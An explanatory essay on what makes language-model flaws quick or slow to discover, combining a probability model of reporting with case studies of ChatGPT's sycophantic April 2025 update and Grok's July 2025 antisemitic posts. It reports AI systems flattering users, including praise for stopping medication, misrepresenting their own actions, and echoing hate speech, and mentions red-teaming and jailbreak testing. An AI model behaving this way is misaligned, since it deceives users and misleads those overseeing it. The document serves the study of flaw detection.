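# Which properties of a language model flaw determine how fast it is discovered

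## What a flaw is, and what counts as discovering it

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on 24 April 2025. By 27 April the company knew something was wrong with the updated model, which flattered its users, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company clearly saw another odd habit in its models, putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors, in November 2025, but it needed months more to trace the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

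A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that writes replies to whatever users type. A few companies offer such models to hundreds of millions of people and revise them often. Nobody can try every use in advance, and many flaws are found only once millions of people are using the model, according to *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). How long a flaw goes undiscovered after release therefore depends on who encounters it and how they interpret it. A flaw's time to discovery is the time from its release to its recognition as a real and repeatable fault, and this figure means little unless we also know who recognised the flaw.

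### Flaws, incidents and known limitations

For decades, the standard practice in software security has been to report a vulnerability privately to the vendor and allow time for a fix before publishing. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) tried to apply this practice to machine learning and found the term "vulnerability" too narrow, because a biased or erratic model can do damage without an attacker exploiting anything. They proposed "flaw" instead, for unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent covers the model's stated purpose, intended uses and expected performance, while scope covers its boundaries, including limitations its developers already know about. Both belong in the model card, which developers publish alongside a model.

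Under this definition, the same output can be a flaw in one model but not in another. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, which had an extensive model card, with a base model that the French company Mistral released for other developers to adapt. The Mistral model's card was sparse, so critics had little to hold it to.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) applied the definition to OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants filed 200 flaw reports against OLMo, and a panel from the institute and its safety partner judged each report against the model card. One participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card could be read as supporting legal advice, and showed that OLMo gave such advice readily and sometimes wrongly. The panel responded by amending the card to rule out legal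 advice, which did not change the model. This is a weakness of any definition tied to documentation, because a developer can remove a flaw by disclaiming it.

A looser definition avoids this by treating a flaw as any model behaviour outside what the developer intended, whether or not it has yet caused harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, counting violations of an "explicit or implicit policy". The drawback is that unwritten intentions have to be inferred, often from how the developer reacts afterwards.

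An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. A model can have a flaw for a year without an incident occurring. An incident also doesn't prove that the model has a flaw. McGregor and colleagues discuss two cases in which lawyers submitted court briefs containing case law that a chatbot had made up. Both were incidents, but they could have been the expected result of a known error rate or a sign of a deeper fault that nobody had disclosed.

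Known limitations are harder to judge as flaws than incidents are, because everyone expects these systems to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report that one junk message got through is almost useless to the vendor, but a recipe for getting any message through is very valuable. The number of outputs needed to show a flaw varies, since some are unacceptable even once and others are flaws only when a huge number of them are biased in the same direction. At DEF CON, the panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because they gave a single example of a failure type the developer already knew about.

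### From a bad output to a known cause

Suppose an update leaves a model prone to misplacing the decimal comma when people write to it in German. Someone first has to ask a question that triggers the error and notice that the total is a hundred times too large. They then have to blame the model rather than a typing mistake, an ambiguous question, or bad luck. Luck is a plausible explanation because a model picks its words partly at random, so the next attempt may come out right. Next, they have to tell someone, and other people have to reproduce the error. Finally, the developer has to confirm it and find its cause.

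Discovery can stop at any of these steps, and it leaves little record when it does. For example, a person who notices that a model got a sum wrong may redo it by hand and not report the error.

Even motivated experts struggled with attribution. McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer at DEF CON who first submitted single prompts that had drawn harmful answers from OLMo. The panel did not accept these as proof, because one success may reflect the number of attempts more than the model. It later offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for demonstrating a systematic failure, and the engineer demonstrated one after several conversations with the judges. Ordinary users lack this feedback. They also lack the event's software, which logged every prompt and answer and so prevented participants from showing only the model's failures.

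Flaws can also be hard to reproduce. If a flaw appears in one out of ten attempts with the same prompt, a sceptic who tries five times has only about a 41% chance of seeing it, and more often than not will reasonably conclude that it doesn't exist. The model may also have changed since the flaw was first seen. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of an online service usually cannot see which version they are using, and that once the vendor has fixed a problem, nobody outside can reproduce it.

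The cause of a flaw may lie outside the model. While working through the DEF CON reports, the panel found a more permissive setup than it expected for WildGuard, the filter meant to stop harmful exchanges. When the filter flagged a prompt, the system passed the prompt back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which is less strict than a guaranteed refusal. Participants couldn't see this, so they could show that the system produced harmful text but not why.

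### Four dates

People describing a flaw tend to conflate four dates: when a user first noticed it, when the public recognised it, when the developer confirmed it, and when the developer repaired it. These dates may be far apart or come in a different order.

Researchers who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT told OpenAI privately and deliberately waited 90 days before publishing, a case that Cattell and colleagues cite as good practice. The flaw was discovered about three months sooner if discovery means that the developer knew about it than if it means that the public did.

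The contrast between the flattery and the goblins also changes when we compare the same stages of each case. OpenAI had noticed and measured the goblin habit by November, fairly soon after the release in which it became clear. Finding the cause took months more, and the fix came later still because GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. With the flattery, OpenAI went from release to recognition to rollback within a week. The two cases do differ a great deal, but much of the difference arose after people first noticed the flaw, and lay in how seriously they took it.

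The sources for the four dates also vary in quality. Developers' own accounts are good sources for the dates of confirmation and repair, and social media posts give a fair idea of when the public recognized the flaw. Usually no one records the first notice, so a published time to discovery is nearly always longer than the time until someone first thought an answer looked odd.

### Five properties that slow discovery

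Five properties of a flaw plausibly account for much of the variation in how fast flaws are discovered. Salience and shareability count as one property because both concern how a human reader reacts to a single example, but they affect different steps, so the table lists them separately. All the examples are invented.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a slow flaw | Step it slows most |
|---|---|---|---|
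| Salience | How likely a person who meets the flaw is to notice that something is wrong | A travel assistant suggests slightly dearer hotels than it should | Noticing |
| Shareability | How well one example, such as a screenshot, convinces people who were not there | A model's advice on careers turns a little gloomier after an update | Reporting, and persuading others to try to reproduce it |
| Trigger rate | The share of requests or conversations in which the flaw shows itself | A model miscounts the days in any period that includes 29 February | Triggering |
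| Verifiability | How easily an ordinary user can check that the output is wrong | A model gives the wrong melting point for an obscure alloy | Noticing and attribution |
| Harm delay | The time between the faulty output and its visible damage | A model recommends a roof sealant that cracks in its third winter | Attribution |
| Context-specificity | Whether the flaw appears only with certain topics, languages, settings or users | A model garbles tenancy law, but only in Welsh | Reproduction |

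Salience and verifiability can differ, though they are easy to confuse. A confident sentence about the alloy has low salience because it looks normal, and a user who did grow suspicious would still need a reference book to check it. A strange claim about a rare disease, however, may startle a reader who has no way to check it.

Trigger rate and context-specificity also overlap. Two flaws might each spoil one request in ten thousand, one at random across all users and the other every time for the few people who write in a particular language. The average rates are identical, but users who encounter the random flaw each see a single odd answer that will not recur, whereas people who write in the affected language see their flaw daily and can reproduce it at will. However, nobody at the developer sees anything wrong until somebody tries that language. Confirmation can stall for the same reason.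 McGregor and colleagues warn that judging a flaw in law, medicine or a particular culture may require a specialist whom the vendor does not employ.

Delayed harm makes a flaw harder to discover, partly because evidence gets lost. By the time a roof leaks because of a chatbot's advice, the owner may have deleted the conversation and the company may have retired the model. The owner is also more likely to blame the sealant, the builder or the weather than the chatbot.

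In an extreme case, several of these properties hinder discovery together. Suppose a model scores job applications and gives candidates with foreign-sounding names half a point less. Each score looks acceptable on its own, and no screenshot would prove the bias. This is a statistical flaw, visible only when someone compares many outputs. Users who each see a handful of scores are unlikely to find it, so discovering it takes search effort, meaning the work of people who are deliberately looking.

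### How users can report a flaw

The simplest way to report a flaw is the thumbs-down button under an answer, which on its own gives the developer a complaint without an explanation. People can also report flaws through forms inside the products, by e-mail, through bug bounty programmes that pay for accepted reports, to security coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center, and to public collections such as the AI Incident Database.

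In April 2025, researchers from Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions proposed an overhaul of how AI flaws are reported. According to Stanford HAI's article on the proposal, companies relied on their own teams and approved contractors to find flaws, and these could not cover the range of real use. Outsiders who found a flaw either e-mailed the developer privately and never heard back, or denounced the company on social media, and neither ensured a fix. Many companies also restricted probing of their models in their terms of service, so well-meaning testers risked being sued or losing their accounts. An earlier review of seven leading developers by some of the same researchers found, according to Stanford HAI's summary, that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection.

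The proposal had three parts: a standard report form with rules of good faith, legal and technical protection for testers who follow those rules, and a coordination centre to pass reports between companies. The centre matters because models built on similar data or designs can share a flaw, and a report sent only to one developer does not help the users of another.

Protection for researchers has improved somewhat since. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, launched a safe harbour for AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Organisations that adopt it agree not to sue good-faith researchers and to grant them limited exemptions from restrictive terms. According to CyberScoop, it covers researchers who study unintended model behaviour as well as those who study security holes. It binds only the organisations that adopt it, and only for systems they own or control.

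Paid programmes for reporting flaws have grown, but they accept a narrow range of reports. Google's AI reward programme, launched in October 2025, excluded jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safeguards) and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek, though the company encouraged people to report them by other routes. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March accepts reports of text that hijacks a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold applies to repeated attempts at one attack and not to trigger rate, so an attack that hardly any user would ever meet can still qualify. For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI decides case by case and looks for a direct path to user harm and a discrete remedy. A drift in a model's tone would be unlikely to meet either condition.

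Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little consistency among them. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Most systems asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version or for how the user had accessed it, which a developer needs to know to reproduce a flaw. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and ordinary users are unlikely to know more. They found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

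Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source form with six required fields that can send one report to many developers, coordinators and databases. It accepts reports of flaws that have not yet harmed anyone, which a channel restricted to incidents would reject. Security researchers tried early prototypes on real flaws they had found before, and their complaints shaped the design. The team leaves to future work whether the form increases the number of reports or speeds up responses to them.

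## A probability model of time to discovery

Four quantities largely determine how soon a flaw draws its first report, and they simply multiply. Call N the number of conversations people have with the language model each day, and q the flaw's trigger rate per conversation. The chance that a person who meets the flaw notices it is s, which depends on both salience and verifiability. The chance that someone who has noticed it then sends a report others can use is r. Each day N × q people meet the flaw, N × q × s of them notice something wrong, and reports arrive at this rate:

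reports per day = N × q × s × r

To turn the rate into a waiting time, consider how the flaw could stay hidden. A single conversation produces a report with the tiny probability q × s × r. The flaw is still unreported on day t only if all N × t conversations so far have failed to produce one, and the chance of that is (1 − q × s × r) raised to the power N × t. For small probabilities this almost exactly equals exp(−N × q × s × r × t), so:

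chance of at least one report by day t = 1 − exp(−N × q × s × r × t)

The average wait for the first report is one divided by the rate, but individual waits vary widely. If reports arrive once every 20 days on average, the first has a 50% chance of arriving within 14 days and a 5% chance of taking more than 60.

Developers rarely act on one report. If it takes k independent reports before anyone acts, the expected wait is k divided by the rate of reports. Shareability has the largest effect on k. A screenshot of a chatbot insisting that a four-letter word has five letters is convincing on its own, so k is close to 1. A slightly gloomier tone in careers advice might take hundreds of reports. The wait also becomes more predictable as k grows. Its standard deviation is about 14% of the average for the fiftieth report, compared with 100% for the first.

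### Three worked cases

Suppose N is 100 million and r is 0.01, so one in a hundred people who notice a flaw report it usefully. All the values are illustrative.

| Flaw | q | s | Reports per day | Average wait for first report | Average wait for 50 reports | Faulty conversations before first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and obvious | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 17 seconds | 14 minutes | 200 |
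| Rare and obvious | 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 0.05 | 20 days | 1,000 days | 200 |
| Common and unnoticeable | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 100 days | 5,000 days | 100 million |

On average, 1 ÷ (s × r) faulty conversations occur before the first report. N and q don't affect this number, because a busier service or a more frequent flaw increases faulty conversations and reports in the same proportion. The unnoticeable flaw spoils 100 million conversations before anyone reports it. The two obvious flaws each spoil about 200, although one takes seconds to be reported and the other takes weeks, so time to discovery is a poor guide to how much damage a flaw did while hidden.

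A trigger rate of one in a hundred is high compared with measured rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4, using another model to label the replies. The most common kind, presenting information as true when the model's own reasoning indicated otherwise, appeared in 322 of every 100,000 replies, and the rarest appeared in about two. A conversation can contain many replies, so the rates per conversation would be somewhat higher.

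### How much rarity can hide

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. At that volume, a flaw that affected one message in a billion would have occurred more than twice a day on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for a smaller service, which would produce an average of one harmful output a day if it received a million queries a day and each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm.

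Only some occurrences lead to a report. With s at 0.5 and r at 0.01 as before, the one-in-a-billion fault would draw its first report after about 76 days, which is still quick for something so rare. Fifty reports would take more than ten years. So at large scale, rarity alone does little to delay discovery when one example is enough to prove the flaw, but it can delay discovery considerably when more are needed.

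In the formula, q and s are interchangeable, so cutting either a hundredfold makes the wait a hundred times longer. But they differ in how low they can go before the flaw stops mattering. A flaw that occurs once in a trillion conversations hardly matters unless that one failure is catastrophic, while a flaw that nobody can notice may still affect everyone who uses the model.

### Adapting the formula to harder flaws

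For a statistical flaw, s is effectively zero, so what matters is how many outputs somebody has to compare. Suppose a model recommends 50% of applicants from one group for interview and 52% of equally qualified applicants from another. Statisticians commonly design a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the power). The number of outputs needed per group is then approximately:

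n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. For rates of 50% and 52%, n is about 9,800 per group. A recruiter who handled 20 applications a week would need almost 19 years to see enough, even with perfect records.

The number of outputs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so telling 50% from 60% takes about 390 outputs per group, while telling 50% from 51% takes about 39,000. A tester who doesn't know which bias to look for needs more. Checking 100 characteristics at the 5% level should produce about five false alarms, and a simple correction for these raises the requirement for the original two-point gap to about 23,000 outputs per group. A program can generate that many outputs quickly, so most of the delay in discovering a statistical flaw is usually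 the time before somebody decides to make the comparison.

Harm delay adds a lag to discovery. If the damage takes three years to appear, the expected wait is roughly three years plus k divided by the rate, and a larger user base shortens only the second term. A flaw that triggers in a million conversations a day would affect about 1.1 billion conversations in those three years. Real lags vary, so the first warnings probably come from cases where the damage appears unusually early. A long lag probably also lowers r.

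A context-specific flaw has a smaller N, because only conversations in the affected context count. Suppose users have 10,000 conversations a day in one language, and a flaw specific to that language spoils one in a hundred of them. If s and r are the same as for the obvious flaws, a report arrives every two days on average. In a language with 100 conversations a day and the same flaw rate, the first report takes 200 days on average. A random flaw that spoiled the same number of conversations across the whole service would have the same report rate but a larger k, because it is harder to reproduce.

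Background complaints make k larger, and they delay the discovery of faint flaws most, because a fainter flaw needs more reports to stand out and gathers them more slowly. Suppose a developer already receives b similar complaints a day, and the new flaw adds a smaller number, a. Over t days the flaw adds a × t complaints, while the ordinary total fluctuates by roughly the square root of b × t. The extra complaints reach three times that fluctuation, a common standard for ruling out chance, after about 9 × b ÷ a² days. With 1,000 background complaints a day, a flaw that adds 50 a day stands out in under four days, while one that adds five a day takes about a year, which is a hundred times longer for a tenth of the daily reports.

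Even this is optimistic, because it assumes a steady background. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than they changed when a new model replaced it. OpenAI's changes to a model's instructions during its deployment complicate this comparison. Still, a flaw may never stand out in a count of complaints if it adds fewer than the usual weekly variation.

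### Why the flaws that remain are the hard ones

A newly released model has many flaws, which are reported at different rates. If reports of a flaw arrive at a constant rate λ, the probability that it is still unreported at time t is exp(−λ × t). Flaws with high rates therefore tend to be reported early, and those with low rates make up a growing share of the unreported flaws.

A hypothetical model has 300 flaws. The average wait before discovery is one day for 100 of them, 100 days for another 100, and 10,000 days for the rest. Users would report about 64 flaws on the first day. After a month, they would have found practically all the one-day flaws and about a quarter of the 100-day flaws. After a year, about 99 flaws would remain, 96 of them from the slowest group, but users would report a new one only about once a month, so the developer might reasonably think the model was nearly free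 of flaws. A falling rate of discovery shows that the easy flaws have run out, but it is much weaker evidence of how many flaws remain.

A smoother spread of rates produces a long tail. If the rates follow an exponential distribution (many flaws with low rates and progressively fewer with high ones), the share of flaws still hidden at time t is β ÷ (β + t), where β is the time by which users have found half of them. Each halving of the hidden share takes longer than the last, whereas the halvings would come at equal intervals if all flaws had the same rate. A flaw that has survived to time t has an even chance of surviving for a further β + t, so the longer it has been hidden, the longer it will probably stay hidden. Records of how long software bugs survive are the nearest real test of this pattern.

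The argument holds only for a fixed set of flaws. Every update can add new ones, including some that are easy to find, so a burst of discoveries after a release doesn't contradict it. The argument also doesn't require flaws to become harder to find over time. In the example, each flaw's discovery rate stays the same, and only the mix of undiscovered flaws changes.

### What a clean test can rule out

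Developers can also find flaws by testing a model before releasing it. Suppose a tester runs n tests and sees no failure. If the true trigger rate is q, the chance of that result is (1 − q) raised to the power n, which falls below 5% once n × q passes about 3. This gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the trigger rate at about 3 ÷ n after n tests without a failure.

A thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a trigger rate as high as 0.3%. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce 300,000 faulty ones. A tester would need 30 million clean tests to lower the bound to one in ten million, the rate of the rare and obvious flaw above. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

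Finding a kind of flaw that nobody has described is harder than counting a known one, since a reviewer may dismiss a single odd example. To account for this in their audit of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their procedure would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour once it appeared ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under those assumptions, they could expect to catch any new kind that occurred in at least 0.00286% of conversations. This threshold is 20 ÷ n, nearly seven times the bound from the rule of three. The audit found no new kind, but a flaw just below the threshold could still appear about 2,900 times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

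### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information from a small test set by looking at near misses. A single answer shows only whether a model misbehaved on that attempt. If a tester asks the same question thousands of times, the share of bad answers gives the question's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a bad answer on any one attempt. Two questions that both look safe may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million.

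Jones and colleagues found that, in most of their data, the highest elicitation probabilities grew in a regular way as the number of questions increased. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the ten highest scores in the test set against the logarithm of the fraction of questions that scored at least as high. They then fitted a straight line to these points and extended it to larger numbers of questions. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare extremes such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions.

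As an invented example, suppose the worst 1% of 1,000 questions have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.03%, and the single worst question has one of about 2%. On the scale that Jones and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in the number of questions halves −log p in this example, from 8 to 4, then to 2 and 1. The worst question among 10,000 should therefore produce the behaviour about 14% of the time, and the worst among 100,000 about 37% of the time. A tester who asked each of the original 1,000 questions once would most likely have seen nothing wrong.

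The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts were far off. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave a larger average error and underestimated the risk about twice as often.

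A tenfold error in a trigger rate causes a tenfold error in the expected wait, so such forecasts can distinguish days from years but not days from weeks. The line depends on only ten points, so an unlucky test set can tilt it. Jones and colleagues extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 tests to a single day of 100 million conversations requires five. They also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of question as the testers, which may fail when people find new uses or adapt their attacks. Most importantly for time to discovery, testers have to name the behaviour in advance, so they can't measure the elicitation probability of a flaw they haven't thought of.

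Several groups have since looked for ways to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. Jones and colleagues had mostly used the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in, because asking every question thousands of times took too much computation. Angell and colleagues instead alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its bad answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered copy. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities around one in ten thousand from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it on small open models, with another model judging which answers were harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another sampling method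 whose estimates could be used in the extrapolation by Jones and colleagues.

People outside a company usually cannot see a model's weights, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It finds the prompts with the most extreme responses, generates variations on them, keeps the most extreme of those, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach a one-in-a-thousand event without thousands of random attempts. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave extremely long answers. However, an artificial process generates the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use.

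Williams and colleagues took the opposite approach, starting from real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model. They removed everything after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used the rates of misbehaviour in these replies as forecasts. When a rate later changed by at least half, the forecast had the direction right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but the real rate was 35.2, mainly because the test setup differed from the live product. Williams and colleagues also point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation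 of one million.

Finding realistic examples of a known rare behaviour also remains difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared methods for finding them, and no earlier training method beat a simple baseline that collects genuine examples by repeated sampling and then trains the model on them. Collecting those examples takes a lot of sampling when the behaviour is very rare.

### Where the assumptions fail

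These methods estimate q. The other two probabilities, s and r, depend on people, and researchers rarely measure them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), one of the few relevant studies of reporting, followed 372 Google developers for nine weeks as they used an internal coding assistant. The developers rated only 0.6% of turns, and 2% of conversations contained any rating.

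This isn't a measurement of r, because it covers all turns, not just those where someone noticed a fault. But Nam and colleagues also used a language model to judge the tone of developers' messages, and classed about 7% of turns, or about 2,500, as negative. There were only about 200 ratings. Even if every rating had been a complaint about one of those turns, the developers would have rated only about 8% of the answers that visibly annoyed them. Many ratings are also praise. Chatterji and colleagues found that 86% of a sample of ChatGPT feedback was thumbs-up. A thumbs-down on its own is seldom a usable report either, so the assumed value of 0.01 for r is plausible, although it could easily be several times too high or too low.

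Estimates of s are no more reliable. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found that 12% of failures were clearly visible in users' replies, but people can notice a fault without mentioning it. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, tenfold errors in both r and s can make the predicted wait wrong by a factor of 100, so the formula is safer for comparing flaws than for predicting when they will be discovered.

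Multiplying averages can also mislead when the quantities are related. People who ask for the melting point of an alloy are mostly people who don't know it, so s is lower among them than among metallurgists. The trigger rate also varies between users. When Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests without changing their meaning, the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. A sceptic who tries to reproduce a flaw in slightly different words may therefore trigger it much less often than the original user did.

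Reports are not independent either. One popular post can prompt hundreds of people to complain about the same screenshot, and one heavy user can file the same complaint every week. If reports come in clusters of ten that each trace back to one observation, 50 reports represent only about five independent observations. A developer who counts every report will act too soon on some rumours, but distrusting such bursts may delay the response to a real flaw.

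Publicity also changes s and r. The common but unnoticeable flaw draws one report every 100 days when s is one in a million. Suppose the first report becomes public and explains what to look for, so that one affected user in ten can now spot the flaw. Reports would jump to 1,000 a day, and the next 49 would arrive in little more than an hour instead of over 13 years. For the rare and obvious flaw, publicity can at most double s, because half the people who meet it already notice it. Even if r also rose tenfold, the next 49 reports would take about 49 days. A flaw that is common but hard to see can therefore become widely known very quickly, provided that somebody believes the first report. Publicity also raises background complaints, because people who have heard about a flaw start to see it in ordinary mistakes.

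## What flaws caught within days have in common

The best-documented case of fast discovery is the flattery that OpenAI introduced into ChatGPT in April 2025 and recognised within three days. The formula predicts a slower discovery, because most people who received a flattering answer had little reason to suspect a problem.

### How OpenAI released and withdrew the update

OpenAI updates ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

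OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good before the release, but none tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' impression against the users' approval and released the update.

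*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that HH, the staff's name for the version that won the A/B test, also made people more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH praised users too much, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the employees are right, people inside the company recognised the flaw before HH was released, and the three days were how long the company took to accept that their concern was valid.

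The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Complaints started right away. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and realized by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) quoted an OpenAI model designer that Monday as saying that the system prompt used at launch had unintended effects, so training may not have been the only cause.

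### Why screenshots exposed what ratings had hidden

A student whose essay ChatGPT calls brilliant will probably enjoy the reply and can't easily tell that the praise is undeserved, so she may sincerely give it a thumbs-up. The A/B test added up many such reactions, which meant the flaw raised the score that OpenAI was relying on to detect flaws. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But a longer test might have misled the company too, because the flattered users were also coming back more often.

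People can judge praise more coldly when it is meant for somebody else, as it is in a screenshot. Users also began to write prompts for which praise was obviously wrong. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) describes one who asked, in deliberately garbled spelling, what his IQ was, and got an estimate of 130 to 145. Another asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". A third claimed that ChatGPT had praised them for steering a trolley to save a toaster at the expense of several animals, according to Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. Flattery is easier to recognize in replies to these prompts than in feedback on a stranger's essay, because people know roughly what an honest answer would look like. OpenAI's release process lacked test questions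 like these for flattery.

Some examples were alarming rather than funny. One Reddit user said ChatGPT had told them it was "so proud" of them for deciding to stop taking their medication. Gerken reported this as the user's claim, and OpenAI declined to comment on it.

### The milder flattery that stayed

Language models were already known to flatter users. A researcher identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic built an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In February 2025, members of OpenAI's own model behaviour team talked about removing "empty praise" from ChatGPT.

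Users had also complained about flattery in an earlier update, which OpenAI released on 27 March. *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025), published on 22 April, two days before the rollout of HH began, described Reddit threads of these complaints with thousands of upvotes. OpenAI did not withdraw the March version in response. When it withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG, because an older one would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had publicly admitted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not replace GG with a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries connect ChatGPT's flattery that spring and summer with mental health crises that took much longer to come to light.

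The same users encountered the same kind of flaw twice within a month, and OpenAI rolled back only the extreme version. The flaw's severity mattered, and the suddenness of the change probably did too, because anyone who had used ChatGPT on Wednesday and again on Saturday could compare its behavior.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because people were already looking for flattery by late April. Altman first acknowledged the problem on 25 April, when he agreed with a post saying that the model had been feeling "very yes-man like lately". HH finished rolling out only that day, so "lately" probably referred at least partly to the March version. If we treat the flattery in both updates as a single flaw that got worse, OpenAI took a month rather than three days to admit it publicly.

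### Grok, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies in public when users of the social network X tag it. xAI changed some of Grok's code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). On 8 July the bot posted antisemitic remarks, recommended Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it noticed bad replies that morning, and it switched off Grok's replies about 16 hours after the change.

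The public response came at about the same time. The Grok account condemned Nazism in a post at around 3 p.m. Pacific, and an hour later it posted about removing the offensive posts (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). In the second post, the account credited the "millions of users on X" with helping xAI to identify problems quickly (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*). A full explanation and apology followed late on Friday 11 July.

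xAI blamed outdated instructions that the code change had brought back, including one to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. These led Grok to match the tone of the thread it was replying to, hate speech included. Some of the offensive posts came without any such prompting, but on xAI's account the flaw was largely context-specific, and context-specific flaws tend to be slow to surface. Grok's was not, because its replies are public. A ChatGPT user who gets a vile answer has to decide to show it to someone, whereas on X anyone reading the thread could see the answer and copy it. The copies also outlived the originals: xAI deleted many of the posts, and Czopek relied on screenshots of them.

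The release time is less certain than xAI's statement implies. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had already changed Grok's published instructions, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and Musk had told users they should notice a difference. Daily Dot (2025) found people sharing strange Grok posts from as early as 5 July. If the weekend's changes contributed to the flaw, people took several days to recognize it rather than several hours.

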